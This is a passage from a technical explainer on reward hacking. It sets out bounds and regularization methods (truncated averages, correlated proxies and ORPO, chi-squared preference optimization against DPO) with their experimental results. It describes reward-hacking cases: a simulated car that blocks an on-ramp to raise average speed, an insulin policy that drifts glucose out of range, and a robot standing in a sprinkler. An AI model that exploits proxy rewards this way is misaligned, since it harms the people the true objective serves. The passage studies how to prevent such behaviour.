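| Sub-Gaussian with scale 1 (Alquier and Guedj) | Plain | 0.067 | 0.10 |
| Range of 2 (KL bound) | Plain | 0.039 | 0.061 |
| Mean square of 1 (Holland) | Truncated | 0.041 | 0.062 |

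So truncation gives almost the same guarantee for heavy-tailed losses as the KL bound gives for bounded ones.

Because m is a mean square, not a variance, adding a constant to every loss can loosen this limit, as it loosened the uncentred bound on exploited error. To fix this, Holland roughly estimates the mean from part of the data, subtracts that estimate from the remaining losses, and truncates the results.

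The result is less satisfactory for general posteriors over an infinite set of predictors. Holland's Theorem 9 assumes three finite moments and gives a limit of roughly

(KL + ½·log(8πm/δ²) + m + ν − 1)/√n,

where m is now an upper limit on every predictor's mean squared loss. The term ν depends on the prior and on how far the truncated averages fall below the true losses. Holland admits that ν may grow with n, in which case the limit could shrink more slowly than 1/√n or not at all, and sees essentially no way to avoid it with this kind of proof.

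### Losses that cannot be negative

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid the ν term for nonnegative losses. They split each loss at a threshold t. The part below t is bounded, so a KL bound applies to it. The part above t contributes at most m/t to the true loss, and the learner chooses t to balance the two. Dropping large losses can only lower the measured loss, so the final bound can use the plain average, and the truncation happens only in the proof.

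This works because rare, huge losses do less harm than rare, huge wins. Suppose a single predictor has a rare loss that a sample of n = 10,000 examples misses with probability ε = 0.05. The loss then occurs about three times per 10,000 examples on average. If the variance is 1, its size is about 58, so a sample that misses it understates the true loss by only about 0.017. This error is √(log(1/ε)/n), which depends on log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

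Their finite-variance version has KL and log(1/ε), but it also multiplies the measured loss by a factor. For the choice among 100 predictors, the constants that they use in their own comparison give

true loss ≤ 1.77 × measured loss + 0.12.

This bound is tighter than the χ² bound when the measured loss is below about 0.42. It must increase with the measured loss. Otherwise we could add 4,000 to every trading strategy's loss, making all the losses non-negative without changing the variance, and get a guarantee that the example contradicts.

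Two papers from 2026 go below a finite variance:

- *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) also assumes non-negative losses and uses plain averages. It needs only a finite moment of some order q between 1 and 2, and the risk of failure enters as log(1/ε) to the power 1 − 1/q. It has no prior or posterior, and measures instead how well the whole class of predictors can fit random noise.
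- *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lₚ Correlation Vα* (2026) allows losses of either sign but bounds only the gap averaged over data sets. The limit shrinks as n to the power −(1 − 1/q). At q = 1.5 the learner needs eight times as much data to halve it, compared with four times under finite variance.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) surveys other results that assume a finite second moment. One of them, by Haddouche and Guedj, stays valid as data keep arriving, but the learner has to choose a parameter before the first example.

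### Which one to change

Replacing the plain average with a truncated one is better when the score is an average of many independent measurements and the large errors come from single measurements. For example, a developer who tests 100 candidate policies on 10,000 episodes each gets a limit of 0.041 with the truncated average. Getting the same limit from the plain average and the finite-variance bound would take about 120 times as many episodes. Setting s requires an upper limit on the mean square, but the finite-variance bound requires a similar number for κ.

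Truncation is harder to justify when measurements are dependent, because Holland's proof assumes independence. Alquier and Guedj assume only that a moment of the average's error is bounded, so their χ² bound may be the safer choice for a heavy-tailed time series, despite its drawbacks.

Truncation does little about systematic errors. A learned reward model typically gives one score per output, and if it overrates invented references, it will do so every time. Averaging 10,000 copies of that score does not reduce the error, and there is no outlier for a robust average to remove. Better averaging of the human ratings used to train the model would not help either if most raters made the same mistake. The developer still needs a cap on the score or a limit on χ² to guard against such errors.

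## Correlated proxies and regularizing the states an agent visits

The variance bound depends on σ, the standard deviation of the proxy error, which makes sense only if the proxy and the true reward share a scale, and many pairs don't. In one traffic simulator, the designer wants short commutes but rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles, and there is no natural way to subtract minutes from kilometres per hour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) avoids the problem by replacing σ with r, the correlation between the two rewards under π0.

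A reward is a *correlated proxy* if r is positive. This fits how designers choose proxies, since faster traffic usually does mean shorter commutes among human drivers. But the definition doesn't constrain the proxy in situations that π0 never reaches. When reinforcement learning maximizes average traffic speed, a self-driving car stops permanently on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then never slows down for merging cars, and everyone behind the stopped car waits forever.

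*Reward hacking*, in their definition, means that a policy optimized for a correlated proxy ends up with a lower true reward than π0. A smaller improvement than expected doesn't count, and neither does damage from a proxy that was bad to begin with. The three-response example from the earlier sections is excluded for the second reason, because its r is −0.34.

### Occupancy measures

In the earlier sections, an output was a whole response with one score. A car acts many times, collects a reward at every step, and affects which states it meets later. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. With a discount factor γ below 1, step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, and these weights sum to 1.

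A policy's return is the average reward over its occupancy measure. The earlier results therefore carry over, with state–action pairs in place of outputs and w as the ratio of the two time shares. Using occupancy measures can make χ² much smaller. In the earlier example of a text with 100 word choices, χ² was 0.1 for each choice and 13,780 for the whole text. If each choice had its own reward, independent of the earlier words, the relevant χ² would be 0.1.

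### The guarantee

Let P be the proxy reward in standardized form, with its mean under π0 subtracted and the result divided by its standard deviation σₚ. Let T be the true reward in the same form, with standard deviation σₜ. The proof applies the variance bound to P − rT, the part of the proxy that a straight-line prediction from the true reward leaves unexplained. Under π0 its variance is

1 + r² − 2r · r = 1 − r².

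So when the policy changes, its mean rises by at most √(1 − r²)·√χ². That rise equals the proxy gain divided by σₚ, minus r times the true gain divided by σₜ. Rearranging gives Theorem 5.1:

true gain/σₜ ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain/σₚ − √(1 − r²)·√χ²].

To make the right-hand side as large as possible, the developer trains the policy to maximize

proxy reward − σₚ√(1 − r²)·√χ².

The penalty uses the proxy's standard deviation, which the developer can measure. It is zero when the correlation r is 1. As r approaches zero, the penalty approaches σₚ√χ², the most the proxy reward can rise, so in that limit no policy can score higher than π0 on this objective.

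If r = 0.8 and a policy's density ratio is linear in the proxy, w = 1 + tP, then √χ² is t and the proxy gain is tσₚ. The theorem therefore guarantees a true gain of (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5√χ², in units of σₜ. The actual gain is the average of tP·T, which is rt, or 0.8√χ². Laidlaw and colleagues show that no policy with the same χ² can have a higher guarantee. The guarantee is still better than the 0.37√χ² that the variance bound would give if applied directly to the proxy error, even if both rewards had the same standard deviation.

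Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, close the gap between 0.5 and 0.8. They calculate the worst true reward consistent with r for any given policy. With G for the proxy gain divided by σₚ, the result is

true gain/σₜ ≥ r·G − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G²).

For the linear policy, G² equals χ², so the second term is zero and the guarantee is 0.8√χ². The newer bound guarantees a larger improvement than Theorem 5.1, but both are positive for exactly the same policies, those with G above √(1 − r²)·√χ², so the newer bound doesn't certify any additional policies as safe.

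For best-of-N sampling with a proxy that is normal under π0 and r = 0.8, Theorem 5.1 guarantees a true gain of 0.45σₜ at N = 5, and the newer bound guarantees 0.54σₜ. Neither guarantees any gain once N exceeds 21, although the true reward would keep rising with N if the two rewards were jointly normal.

### When the linear policy is unavailable

Like the worst-case policy for the variance bound, the linear policy has to drop its lowest-scoring options once χ² is large. Its true gain then depends on more than r.

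An agent may also be unable to choose its occupancy measure freely. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' counterexamples, with r = 0.5, the agent is in situation A two thirds of the time and situation B one third, and it cannot influence which.

| Situation and action | True reward | Proxy reward | Share under π0 | Share under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first action | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
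| A, second action | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B, any action | 0 | −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Always taking the first action in A raises the true reward by 0.67 and the proxy by 0.33, but Theorem 5.1 guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.49. No policy available to the agent has a positive guarantee. The linear policy would have to spend less time in B, which the agent can't do. In one-step problems like this one, a developer can instead measure the correlation within each situation, as the variance bound allows. Within A the two rewards are perfectly correlated, and the guarantee equals the actual gain of 0.67.

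The restrictions get tighter in problems with many steps, because an agent may have to pass through poor states to reach good ones. Laidlaw and colleagues find no simple condition for when a positive guarantee is possible, but they show that for every r there is some problem in which maximizing the bound yields the optimal policy.

### Penalizing actions instead of states

RLHF penalizes the difference between the action probabilities of π and π0 in each state. Over many steps, small differences in action can lead to very different states. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy controlling a simulated insulin pump gives slightly less insulin than π0 at each step. Its action probabilities stay close to those of π0, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

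Their Theorem A.5 turns this into an impossibility result. To see how the construction works, let r = 0.8 and γ = 0.99. The agent spends 90% of its time in states it can't influence, where the two rewards agree. Under π0, the other 10% is split equally between a good state, with true reward 1 and proxy reward −1, and a trap, with true reward −1 and proxy reward 1. In the good state, π0 has a 1% chance per step of entering the trap, which has no exit.

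Now let π double that chance to 2%. The share of time in the trap rises from 5% to 6.7%, which raises the proxy reward by 0.033 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. The KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the good state is 0.004 nats. If γ is 0.999 and the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the KL divergence is ten times smaller and the damage is the same. So for any fixed penalty on actions, the harmful policy beats π0 at some γ. The theorem covers every divergence in the family that includes KL and χ², and every increasing function of those divergences, so taking a square root or raising the coefficient doesn't help.

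A penalty on occupancy measures does outweigh this policy's proxy gain. The χ² between the time shares is about 0.011 in both versions, so the penalty is 0.6 × √0.011 ≈ 0.063, nearly twice the gain.

For a language model that gives one response to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. For KL, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that they are the same even when each token counts as a separate action, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The proof doesn't cover a model that browses the web or holds a conversation, where the next state also depends on a web page or a person. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distinction to start mattering for language models in those settings.

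### Estimating χ² with a discriminator

Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a policy in a complicated simulator. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates the density ratio from samples instead, by repeating these steps:

1. Run both π and π0 and record the states and actions that each one visits.
2. Train a *discriminator*, a second neural network, to tell the two sets of records apart. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs log w for each state–action pair.
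3. Estimate χ² as the average of w − 1 over the records from π.
4. Subtract λw/√χ² from the proxy reward of each pair, where λ is the penalty coefficient. This term comes from differentiating λ√χ² with respect to the occupancy measure.
5. Improve π on the adjusted rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The exponential of a network's output can be enormous, and training crashed until they limited the size of the adjustment in step 4. They also discard the top and bottom 1% of values when averaging in step 3, which can remove the rare, large density ratios the method is meant to detect. For the earlier policy that produces a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time, χ² is about 100, but all of that comes from the top 1% of values, so the trimmed estimate would be about zero. Step 4 would still penalize the response, up to the limit, but a developer couldn't use the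 trimmed estimate to check whether the guarantee holds.

### Experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments:

- **Traffic:** the merging problem described above. π0 imitates a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. π0 imitates a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies.
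- **Glucose:** the policy doses insulin for a simulated diabetic. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy favours saving money on insulin.
- **Language model:** a reward model with 70 million parameters serves as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward, for a policy with 1.4 billion.
- **Gridworld:** a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. π0 is a well-trained policy that acts at random 10% of the time.

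They trained each combination of penalty and coefficient with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward and the standard deviation across seeds at each method's best coefficient. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands. Higher rewards are better.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² on actions | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
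| χ² on states | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | – | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | – | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| KL on states | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | – | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | – | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
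| π0 | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | – | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

Without a penalty, all five policies hack the proxy. In the glucose task, penalizing states and actions instead of actions alone makes a far larger difference than switching from KL to χ². χ² does much better than KL on the same target only in the gridworld. KL on states does best in the pandemic task, though it closes only about a fifth of the gap between π0 and a policy trained on the true reward. In the traffic task, χ² on states alone does worse than either penalty on actions.

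The gap for the language model is small: χ² improves on π0 by 0.57 and KL by 0.44, and the KL runs vary by 0.27. The better argument for χ² there is reliability. It beat π0 at five of the nine coefficients, spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' responses with those of π0, the median win rates were 52.8% for χ² and 51.5% for KL, but one KL run won only 12% of the time. (These runs penalized χ² itself, not its square root, so they don't quite test the theorem's objective.)

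All of these results use the true reward to choose the coefficient λ, which a developer couldn't do in practice. In theory, λ should be σₚ√(1 − r²). For χ² on states and actions, the best λ was 0.2σₚ in the traffic, glucose and gridworld tasks, which is the value the formula gives for a correlation of 0.98. For a correlation of 0.8, it gives 0.6σₚ.

When λ = σₚ, no policy can beat π0 on the objective, so these runs check how accurately training maximizes it. The glucose run ended at −113, far below π0's −73, and the gridworld run ended at 7.99, above π0's 5.86. In both tasks, training moved the policy a long way with nothing to gain, so it was not maximizing the objective very accurately.

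### What later work found

Liu and colleagues argue that the original discriminator was trained too little, so they give it many more updates. In the gridworld, this cut to an eighth the time ORPO spent in state–action pairs that never appeared in samples from π0. The true reward improved in the pandemic and glucose tasks but fell in traffic and in the gridworld, where it went from 9.10 to 7.96. Estimating w more accurately also takes much more data. Their error bound shrinks at best with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes at least 16 times as many samples.

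Their method trains against the worst-case true reward and chooses r without using the true reward. It improved on π0 in all five environments, although ORPO, with a coefficient chosen using the true reward, scored higher in three of them. They also tried nine values of r in four environments, with the matching theoretical λ for ORPO. By my count, their method beat π0 in 13 of the 36 cases and ORPO in 15. In the gridworld, ORPO's true reward was below 1 at every value of r, with λ between 0.021 and 0.05. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported about 8 or more for coefficients of 0.025 and 0.05, so ORPO seems sensitive to implementation details.

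The bounds did not guarantee these successes. For the policies that Liu and colleagues selected, the worst-case change in true reward was −1.4 standard deviations in the gridworld, −1.7 in glucose, −63 in the pandemic task and −268 in traffic. π0 scores zero on this measure by definition. Since the two bounds always have the same sign, Theorem 5.1 can't rule out hacking for these policies either. The policies improved on π0 because the true rewards were much more favorable than the worst case.

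Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested the objective without relying on its optimizer. In each of four gridworlds, they trained a safe policy to serve as π0, a hacking policy, and a good policy that learned from the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty coefficient would rank the good policy above the other two. Such a coefficient existed in 23 of 80 cases with the √χ² penalty and in 19 with the KL penalty. In one gridworld, no coefficient ever did this. When the good policy is very different from π0, a penalty strong enough to rule out hacking often rules out the good policy too. The test is somewhat harsh, because a compromise between π0 and the good policy might have ranked above all three.

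### Knowing the correlation

The developer can measure σₚ directly and needs σₜ only to convert the guarantee into units of true reward, but r is harder to determine. For a learned reward model, Laidlaw and colleagues show that r is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error under π0 is at most ε times the variance of the true reward. The best linear prediction of the true reward from the proxy has a mean squared error of (1 − r²)σₜ², so for ε below 1 the stronger bound r ≥ √(1 − ε) also holds. With ε = 0.36, this raises the lower bound on r from 0.64 to 0.8.

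Liu and colleagues suggest labelling a sample of state–action pairs with the true reward and computing a confidence interval for r. With 100 labels and a measured correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% interval is 0.72 to 0.86, and a cautious developer would use the lower end. But that interval assumes roughly normal data. A sample that misses a rare, huge error overstates r, just as it understates σ. If the proxy's only flaw were the earlier one-in-a-million error of 1,000, and the true reward had a standard deviation of 1, r would be 0.71. Most samples would miss the error and show a perfect correlation, so the developer would remove the penalty.

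## Chi-squared preference optimization

The methods in the previous section start from a proxy reward that someone has already written or trained. Many developers of language models instead adjust the model directly to fit people's choices between pairs of responses, without training a separate reward model. Every policy trained this way still has a proxy reward built in, and training can exploit its errors.

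### How DPO works

The best-known method of this kind is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which every response has a true reward and people prefer response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

where d is the reward of A minus the reward of B. If the rewards are equal, this is 50%. If A is one point better, it is 73%, and if A is five points better, 99.3%.

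DPO combines this with a formula from the earlier sections. The policy that maximizes reward minus β times KL has a density ratio w proportional to exp(reward/β). Taking logarithms gives

reward = β·log w + a constant for each prompt.

We can also invert the formula to get a reward from a policy. Any policy would be optimal for the reward function β·log w, which is called the policy's *implied reward*. The unknown constant doesn't matter, because it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO searches for the policy whose implied reward makes people's actual choices most probable. For example, if β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of a preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, their implied rewards differ by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance of the choice that people made.

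DPO's weakness is that it treats the implied reward as exact. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two responses with almost equal estimated rewards, where the estimate for the slightly better one is much less certain. DPO favours the uncertain response, although the other is the sensible choice. In the paper's experiments, DPO improved every base model for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then made it much worse. Stopping when the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest did not give the best model.

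### Replacing the logarithm

Huang and colleagues proposed χ²-preference optimization, or χPO, which replaces log w with w + log w. The implied reward becomes

reward = β·(w + log w) + a constant for each prompt,

and the rest of DPO stays almost the same. The main other change is that χPO clips the difference between two implied rewards when it exceeds a fixed limit.

The new formula comes from a new penalty, β·(χ²/2 + KL). This penalty is β times the average under π0 of

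f(w) = (w − 1)²/2 + w·log w.

For each small unit of probability moved onto a response, the policy gains that response's reward and the penalty rises by β times the derivative of f, which is w + log w. At the optimum, reward − β·(w + log w) must be the same for every response, since otherwise we could improve the policy by moving probability from one response to another.

The KL part of the penalty makes this argument valid. Under a pure χ² penalty, the derivative is w − 1, which is finite at w = 0, so the optimal policy may give poor responses zero probability, like the clipped straight-line policies in the earlier sections. The reward of such a response could be anything below the cutoff, so the policy no longer determines the reward. With KL in the penalty, the derivative falls to minus infinity as w approaches zero, and every response keeps some probability. A small amount of KL is enough.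 Huang and colleagues prove almost the same guarantee for w + γ·log w, for any γ in (0, 1].

The two formulas differ most for responses with high estimated reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest density ratio of the optimal policy can reach about exp(R/β) under a KL penalty, but at most 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 22,026 and 11. Suppose π0 produces some response once in a million times, and the reward estimate is 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The KL policy produces it once in 46 times, and the mixed policy about once in 113,000. For responses with low estimated reward, the logarithm dominates and the two policies behave alike.

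### The guarantee

Huang and colleagues assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that true rewards lie between 0 and R, and that both responses in every pair come from π0. They also assume that the set of candidate policies includes the best one under the mixed penalty. Let X be the error in the trained policy's implied reward, and σ its standard deviation under π0. The four-step proof below uses the centred variance bound where the original uses the looser uncentred one.

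1. Fitting the choices makes σ small. The data come from π0, so an implied reward that was badly wrong about π0's usual responses would fit people's choices badly. With n comparisons, σ² shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
2. The variance bound extends this accuracy to other policies. For any policy, the exploited error is at most σ√χ², and so is the amount by which the implied reward can underrate the policy's gain.
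3. The trained policy maximizes its own implied reward minus β·(χ²/2 + KL). This is true by construction, since the implied reward is the one that makes the policy optimal.
4. The penalty cancels most of the trained policy's exploited error. What remains is at most σ√χ² − βχ²/2, and this is never more than σ²/(2β), however large χ² is.

Now take any other policy π′ for comparison. Putting the steps together, its true reward exceeds that of the trained policy by at most

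σ√χ²(π′) + β·(χ²(π′)/2 + KL(π′)) + σ²/(2β).

The first term accounts for how much the implied reward may underrate π′. The second is the loss due to the penalty, which discourages the policy from moving as far as π′. The third is the error that the policy can still exploit. If π′ is π0, the first two terms vanish, so training can make the model worse by at most σ²/(2β).

Step 4 fails with a KL penalty alone. χ² can grow exponentially with KL, so σ√χ² − β·KL has no useful maximum.

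Theorem 3.1 in the paper replaces σ with the accuracy that n comparisons guarantee. With the best choice of β, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy falls short of π′ by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C′ · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

- **C′** is the coverage coefficient of π′, or 1 + χ²(π′). Competing with a policy that has twice the coverage coefficient takes twice as many comparisons.
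- **n** is the number of comparisons. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many.
- **|Π|** is the number of candidate policies. It enters through its logarithm, so a million times as many candidates add only 14 to log(|Π|/δ).
- **e^(2R)** reflects how little a one-sided choice reveals. People choose a response 99.3% of the time if it is five points better and 99.8% of the time if it is six points better, so telling these cases apart takes many comparisons.
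- **V** is the largest difference between the implied rewards of two responses to the same prompt, under any candidate policy. It is at most 2R if the candidates come from reward functions with values between 0 and R.

The theorem is useful for seeing how the shortfall scales, but not for estimating its absolute size. For example, when R = 1, V = 2, C′ = 2, and there are a million candidate policies and a 5% risk of failure, the constants in the full version of the theorem imply that guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 would take several billion comparisons.

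The best β also depends on C′, which a developer usually doesn't know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for every π′ at once, but the shortfall then grows in proportion to C′ instead of √C′. A policy with twice the coverage coefficient therefore requires four times as many comparisons for the same shortfall.

### Covering one policy or all of them

Without step 4, the bound would include the χ² of the trained policy, which is unknown before training, so the guarantee would have to allow for the worst candidate. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that DPO's data requirement does grow with the largest coverage coefficient of any candidate policy. Learning theorists call this dependence *all-policy concentrability*. χPO needs only *single-policy concentrability*, meaning that the data have to cover the policy it is compared with, but not every candidate.

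A policy that always gives the same response has a coverage coefficient of 1/p, where p is the probability of that response under π0. If π0 gives a particular good answer half the time, the policy that always gives that answer has C′ = 2. If the candidates also include a policy that always gives a response with probability one in a million under π0, the largest coefficient is a million. A guarantee that depends on the coverage of all policies then requires 500,000 times as much data as one that depends only on the coverage of the good policy.

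This advantage does not depend on heavy tails. With bounded rewards, every moment of the error is finite and the KL bound also holds. But the KL bound depends on the range of the errors, which may not shrink as data accumulate, while σ does shrink. After a million comparisons, the implied reward can be almost perfect on π0's usual responses and still be wrong by R on a response that nobody compared. χ² penalizes making that response common far more heavily than KL does.

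### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and four possible responses. With 1,000 comparisons, the example looks like this.

| Response | Probability under π0 | True reward | Rival reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that one of the two reward functions is correct but not which one. In about 14% of data sets, neither rare response appears in any comparison. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. No method can reliably find the good rare response from such data, but a sensible method should still find the safe response, which has a coverage coefficient of only 2.

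The next table shows the outcome when the learner picks the wrong reward function. Always giving the safe response would earn 0.5, and π0 earns 0.25.

| β | DPO: share of rare and bad | DPO: true reward | χPO: share of rare and bad | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.365 | 0.1% | 0.312 |
| 0.145 | 3.0% | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.437 |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.433 | 0.3% | 0.478 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.022 | 0.5% | 0.497 |
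| 0.01 | 100% | 0.000 | 2.4% | 0.488 |

At β = 0.05, DPO almost always gives a response that appears in no comparison. It reduces the probability of the safe response from 50% to 4% and the probability of the common bad response to almost zero, so every response in the data becomes less likely. Several groups have seen DPO lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses in practice, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of extrapolation can be a cause. χPO raises the probability of the safe response to 99%.

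DPO does well here if β is close to 0.145, so this prompt alone doesn't show that it must fail. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which the safe response is only slightly better than the others. A policy can learn such a small difference only if β is small, but DPO with a small β does very badly on the first prompt. With a million comparisons and the same bad luck, DPO with the best single β falls about 0.006 short of the safe policy on average, while χPO can get within 0.00003. DPO's shortfall is also small, but it shrinks only as 1/log n, so increasing the number of comparisons from a million to a trillion only halves it.

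A popular remedy adds a term to DPO's objective that keeps π0's usual responses likely. It doesn't help in this example because the two candidate policies score equally on the added term, so the learner can still pick the wrong one.

### Experiments

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1b, a small language model, to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which has about 93,000 training comparisons. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries of 512 posts with the reference summaries. The table gives each model's win rate, in percent, with the standard error over three random seeds.

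| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO are indistinguishable. χPO is much better when the developer trains for too long or sets β too low, although it also gets worse by the fourth epoch at β = 0.05. DPO's collapse at β = 0.005 fits the theory. If rewards ranged from 0 to 1, the largest density ratio at that β could be about e^200 under a KL penalty but no more than 201 under χPO's mixed KL and chi-squared penalty.

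Comparing the two methods at the same β is not quite fair, because the mixed penalty is stronger. Huang and colleagues found that χPO stayed much closer to π0 in KL than DPO did at the same β, and they did not try DPO with a β above 0.05. The results are good evidence that χPO tolerates bad settings, but not that its best setting beats DPO's. Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model runs, which used an explicit reward model, gave similar results.

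The density ratio w of a long response can be enormous, because it is a product over many tokens. Huang and colleagues found that such large ratios could make training unstable, so they used w^α + γ·log w instead, and searched over α = ¼ or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1. DPO did not have these parameters to tune. Their list of settings appears to show α = ¼ for five of the six rows in the table, and α = 1 only for two epochs at β = 0.05.

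With α = ¼, the penalty is based on the average of w^1.25 instead of w². This average determines the Rényi divergence of order 1.25, and Hölder's inequality pairs it with the fifth moment of the error. At β = 0.005 and γ = 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1, this penalty allows density ratios of up to about 1.6 billion, compared with 201 for χ². Huang and colleagues say that their proof still works for such penalties, but that the shortfall shrinks more slowly as n grows. The experiments therefore mostly support a penalty between KL and χ².

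Barla and colleagues, who did not develop chi-squared preference optimization, tested it on larger models, though they have a rival method, PEPO. PEPO splits the comparisons into several parts and trains a separate DPO policy on each. It then favours responses to which all the policies give a reasonable probability. The table shows how often each method's model, at its best epoch, beat the model it started from on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of instructions.

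| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 87.2 ± 1.2 |
| χPO | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 82.8 ± 1.3 |
| DPO with the extra term described above | 69.7 ± 1.6 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

χPO clearly improved both models but came second. Barla and colleagues point out that its guarantee didn't apply here, because the comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses by many different models, including GPT-4, and not from π0. Fitting these comparisons makes the implied reward accurate on the other models' responses, but χPO still measures distance from π0. It can therefore allow responses that are common under π0 but absent from the data, and discourage responses that are rare under π0 but well represented in the data. Training on other models' responses is common, since a developer usually can't obtain the probabilities a proprietary model gave its outputs. Barla and colleagues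 expect χPO to do better, relative to PEPO, on comparisons between π0's own responses.

PEPO's guarantee doesn't require knowing where the data came from, but its bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses. That number is extremely large for language models, whereas the bound in Theorem 3.1 depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. χPO assumes clean preference labels, and *SquareχPO* (2025) extends it to labels that are corrupted or have to stay private.

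A developer who prefers an explicit reward model can add the χ² penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for that method, without the factor V. They have to modify the penalty slightly, so that it stops growing once π exceeds π0 by a large factor, because the developer can estimate the penalty only from a sample of prompts. A developer can also apply the penalty without training, when a model chooses among sampled responses.

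### Preferences without a reward

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow cycles, so if most people prefer A to B and B to C, most must also prefer A to C. Real groups don't always behave like this, so some researchers allow any pattern of preferences. There may then be no best response, so the usual goal is a *minimax winner*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single policy is no longer enough. Their Theorem 7.1 describes two patterns of preference, each with a minimax winner whose density ratio never exceeds 2. For any learning method and any amount of data, at least one of these patterns results in a policy that some opponent beats at least about 53% of the time, on average over data sets.

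An example shows how this can happen. Suppose π0 gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C. People are evenly split between A and B. In one world, they prefer A to C 75% of the time and always prefer C to B. In the other world, A and B swap places. The minimax winner always gives A in the first world and always gives B in the second, and both policies have a coverage coefficient of 2. But the data contain only comparisons of A with B, which look the same in both worlds. Whatever policy the learner chooses, some opponent beats it at least 58% of the time in one of the two worlds. The Bradley–Terry model rules this out, because if A and B are equally good, C must do equally well against both.

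Huang and colleagues also give a version of χPO for general preferences, which trains the policy over many rounds against its own earlier versions. It works if, for every policy, the data cover some opponent that does nearly as well against that policy as the best opponent does. This condition is stronger than covering a single policy but much weaker than covering all policies.

### What later theory says about KL

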